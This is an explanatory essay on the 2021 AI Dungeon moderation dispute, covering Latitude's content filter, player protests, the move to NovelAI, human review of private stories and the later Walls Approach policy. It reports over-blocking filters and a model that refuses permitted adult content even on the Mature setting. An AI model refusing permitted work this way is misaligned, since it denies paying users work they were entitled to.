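Players also review-bombed the game, posting many low ratings at once in protest. Its Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, was down to 2.6 about three weeks after the filter started and still falling. If the rating had been 4.8 in late April and Google had simply averaged all ratings, new one-star ratings would have had to make up 58 percent of the total. But Utah Business doesn't say when the rating was 4.8, so part of the fall may have come before the filter. Google Play also gives recent ratings more weight, so a sudden protest lowers the rating more than it would in a simple average.

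The evidence for cancelled subscriptions is weaker. Wired mentions "claims of canceled subscriptions" on social media but gives no number, and Latitude doesn't seem to have published one. Some people who said they were leaving may have stayed, and others probably left without announcing it.

Some players went to NovelAI, a new story-writing service that promised privacy and planned to use GPT-Neo, an open model outside OpenAI's control. The Utah Business reporter watched NovelAI's Discord server grow from no members to over 6,000 within days of Latitude's announcement, before the service offered even an early test version.

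Joining a Discord server is free, and many of the 6,000 members may only have been curious or may have kept playing AI Dungeon. The group was equal in size to 30 percent of the 20,000 people who, according to OpenAI's website, played the game each day, but to well under 1 percent of the million or more who had played each month in 2020. Similarly, a player could leave a one-star rating and keep paying for the game.

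Subscriber numbers are a better guide. CoreWeave, which rented computing power to NovelAI, reported that the service reached 40,000 registered users in three months and that it had more than 10,000 active subscribers. These figures come from an advertisement for CoreWeave's services and don't show how many subscribers had played AI Dungeon. Many probably had, since NovelAI let new users load their old files and continue stories they had begun elsewhere, and AI Dungeon had hardly any other competitors.

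Players who switched to NovelAI accepted a much smaller model. NovelAI's main storytelling model was a version of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Some players probably cared more about privacy and freedom than about the quality of the writing, although AI Dungeon's free players had never had the best version of GPT-3.

### The argument over private fiction

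Few of the players whom journalists quoted defended the banned material. Those who spoke to Vice accepted that Latitude had to moderate content but thought its method blocked far too much. Mimi, the prolific player whom Wired interviewed, understood why the company would police text that others could see. Utah Business found more resistance, writing that many users were understanding about the change but "many more aren't." It attributed their anger mainly to the censorship, the mistaken flags and the reading of private stories, which is consistent with the other reports.

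Some players argued that private fiction harms no one, because no child took part in making the text and nobody but the player saw it. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's case study mocked the idea of protecting "procedurally generated children". It is usually true that no child took part, though players can put real people into their stories.

The second part leaves out the companies. Someone who writes in a notebook involves nobody else, whereas AI Dungeon's players were asking OpenAI's computers to write the next passage. Altman objected that this was "not the future for AI that any of us want", which is a view about what a company should build and doesn't depend on who reads the result. OpenAI could hold that view, and make it a condition of using GPT-3, without proving that a private story had hurt anyone. The model also sometimes showed such material to players who had not asked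 for it, and a block protected them.

Players had a stronger case when they argued that private and published text are different. Unlike a private story, a published one reaches people who didn't choose to write it and may set the tone for a community. This difference is a good reason to leave private stories unread, but a weaker argument against limiting the model, which generates the same text whether or not the player later publishes it.

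The fear that the ban would widen was partly justified. Latitude had promised to keep allowing adult content and violence, but within months players were running into OpenAI's filter, and in August Latitude itself complained of "broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies". The wider restrictions came from OpenAI, Latitude's supplier, and Latitude then negotiated a way around much of the filtering, which players could not have foreseen in April.

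Players such as CabbieCat, the abuse survivor, and the married man who spoke to Vice argued that AI Dungeon had therapeutic value. The married man had previously used the chatbot Replika, where he could be rude or emotional without feeling judged. CabbieCat thought AI Dungeon was unusual because its stories persisted and the player helped build them.

These are two people's accounts of what helped them, and neither offers clinical evidence that the game works as therapy. Latitude now warns in its *Community Guidelines* that it has not calibrated or trained AI Dungeon to give mental health advice or therapy. NovelAI was bolder about therapeutic use, and CoreWeave listed "new forms of interpersonal therapy" among the things it hoped users would explore.

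But the case for privacy doesn't depend on whether the game works as therapy. Vice compared a survivor's story to a diary, and a diary is private whether or not writing it helps the writer. Monitoring also burdens players even when no one reads their stories. AetherDevSecOps, the researcher who found the security flaw, wrote that players now had to make "a mental check" of whether each input was appropriate.

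CabbieCat didn't believe that Latitude had made the changes to protect survivors, and suspected that it wanted to shed its reputation for pornography. Latitude's promise to keep allowing adult material and the pressure from OpenAI both count against that suspicion.

### Refusing, punishing and reading

In April 2021 Latitude refused to generate certain text, punished players over it and had staff read their stories. Players often objected to all three together, but a company can do any one without the others, and each needs its own justification.

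Refusing to generate a text is the easiest measure to defend, because the company owns or rents the model and the player can still write the passage without it. When the refusal is correct, the player loses only the model's help with something the rules forbid. A mistaken refusal spoils part of a product the player may have paid for, so the company still owes its customers a reasonably accurate filter.

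Banning players is harder to defend when the model may have written the offending text. The anonymous commenter on Techdirt claimed that players lost their accounts just for submitting the model's output back to it. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but it is consistent with Latitude's later admission about wrongful bans.

The best defence of reading private stories is that it protects players from the filter, but this applies only if the company punishes players over flagged content. If a flag can lead to a player losing their account, a person ought to check it first, and may need to read the rest of the story to judge it fairly. When the company only stops the model from writing something, no player is accused, and the one remaining reason to read the story is to improve the filter.

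A company can therefore keep the ban but stop punishing players and end most human review of their stories. Latitude came to accept the drawback that someone who deliberately and repeatedly asks for the forbidden material will keep their account, and the company may never know who they are.

### From silence to the Walls Approach

Latitude took several months to reverse course. Three weeks after the filter started, Utah Business reported that the company had done nothing about the community's concerns and had not answered the magazine's request for comment. Latitude had already responded to other journalists, rather than to the players. Walton told Vice at the end of April that when Latitude made mistakes, "we will own them", and a spokesperson told Wired in early May that the company was refining both the filter and the content rules.

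In mid-August 2021 Latitude announced an agreement with OpenAI under which a flag from OpenAI's filter would no longer stop a player from continuing. The filter still checked each input, and GPT-3 wrote the next turn if the input passed. Latitude's software sent flagged inputs to a model that Latitude ran itself, in line with the announcement quoted by Techdirt: "those requests will be handled by our own AI models".

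False positives now did much less harm, because a player whose harmless scene set off the filter got a slower reply instead of no reply. Latitude warned players about the slowdown, and the writing was probably worse too, since the company had no model as large as GPT-3. OpenAI no longer had to generate text that its filter had flagged. Latitude's own ban stayed in place, because the company had promised to remove only the restrictions that went beyond its own policies.

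Latitude also stopped having staff read private stories that month. In its 2023 apology, Latitude wrote that players had made it "loud and clear" that this was an invasion of privacy, and that it agreed with them. The agreement with OpenAI may have mattered as much as the complaints, which Latitude had known about since April. Latitude says OpenAI's policy required it to review stories by hand, so it probably could not have stopped without OpenAI's consent, and the two changes came in the same month.

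An undated roadmap, apparently from the following months, lists more changes. Latitude had restored publishing and the Explore feature, which it had switched off during the dispute, and had rebuilt Griffin, the game's free model, on GPT-J. NovelAI's main model was also a fine-tuned GPT-J, so for a while players who had left for NovelAI over the filter and players who had stayed with the free version of AI Dungeon were using closely related models.

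In 2022 Latitude published the Walls Approach, a policy under which the filter would stop the model from generating banned content but would no longer be used to catch players. Latitude would not punish players or read their private stories.

Latitude also changed its main AI supplier, and says that the game no longer depends on any single one. An entry in its *Product Updates* records a later return to OpenAI, when the default model for new subscribers changed from one by AI21, an Israeli company, to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Unlike in 2021, Latitude now had alternatives if a supplier changed its terms.

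In the 2023 apology, Latitude told the affected players it was "deeply sorry". It wrote that parts of what happened were outside its control, but that it was "accountable for choosing our tech partners". It had also parted ways with employees and consultants whose advice it now regretted. It said players now "rarely have issues with our filters" but gave no figures.

### The current rules

Latitude still runs AI Dungeon, and on 26 August 2026 it opened a second game, Voyage, to everyone. Voyage has firmer role-playing rules and tracks things such as a character's health and possessions.

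AI Dungeon now treats private and published stories differently. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the company does not flag, suspend or ban players for anything in unpublished single-player stories. Stories are private by default. Players can make a story "unlisted", which lets anyone with the link read it, and the Community Guidelines also exempt unlisted stories made for personal use.

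Anything public has to follow the guidelines, including comments and usernames. Before a player publishes a scenario, an AI program rates it as Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated. Some of the rating rules still depend on single words. Any mention of a succubus makes a scenario at least Mature, and "NSFW" makes it Unrated. A crude rule does less damage here because it changes a label and leaves the story intact. Players who disagree with a rating can request human review.

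In private play, the filter checks the model's replies. The software generates several possible replies to each input, and if one fails the check, the player gets another. If the filter wrongly rejected 5 percent of harmless replies, the software generated three each time, and the errors were independent, all three would fail about once in 8,000 turns. The errors won't be fully independent, since the replies continue the same story, but the player should still see far fewer interruptions. If every reply fails, the player sees a message explaining what happened and offering ways to continue.

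Latitude has also reworded the ban, which in 2021 covered anything "sexual or suggestive involving minors". Its page *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?* now prohibits content that "promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children". Read literally, the new wording could allow a survivor's serious account of abuse, which the old wording might have banned. But the filter may not be able to distinguish such an account from prohibited content, and Latitude still names the filter after "Sexual Content Involving Minors".

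Adults can still write explicit stories, but they have to change the safety setting first. Its levels are Safe, Moderate and Mature, and according to Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* it starts at Safe. Even on Mature, a model sometimes replies that it can't continue. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* attributes this to the model's "censored training data", not to the game's filter. Suppliers can therefore still restrict AI Dungeon's stories through how they train their models, even when Latitude's rules allow the content.

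### The button for reporting a mistake

Latitude promises that when the model reaches one of its limits, "humans never review cases where this happens". Its explanation of the safety settings makes that promise less clear. Latitude acknowledges there that the filter is not always accurate. A player who gets a mistaken warning can press a button to continue, which also sends the story "anonymously" for review so that the company can improve the filter.

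Both statements would be true if only software reviewed these stories, but Latitude doesn't say who or what reviews them. If people do, Latitude would need to add an exception to its promise for stories that players send in themselves. It makes similar exceptions in its 2026 answer on whether the team reads unpublished content, which says that staff read players' inputs only with permission, when a player asks for support, or when a player submits feedback through a feature named "Improve the AI". Latitude doesn't mention the button there. The button may be part of that feature or may have changed since 2024.

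Choosing to send one story is very different from having a stranger open it without asking, as happened in 2021. But the choice is not entirely free, because the same button sends the story and continues the game. A player whose harmless but very personal scene has set off the filter may press it just to keep playing. Removing the account name also leaves any real names or recognisable events in the text, a risk that Latitude acknowledged after the leak on 4chan.

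Latitude's *What’s the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* states that "even Latitude staff cannot see" private stories, because the company encrypts them on its server. But the model needs unencrypted text to continue a story, so Latitude's systems decrypt parts of it for every turn. Encryption protects stored stories against a thief, and perhaps against a curious employee, but players still have to trust Latitude with the decrypted text. Latitude could make that easier by stating who reviews the stories sent through the button, and by letting players continue without sending one.
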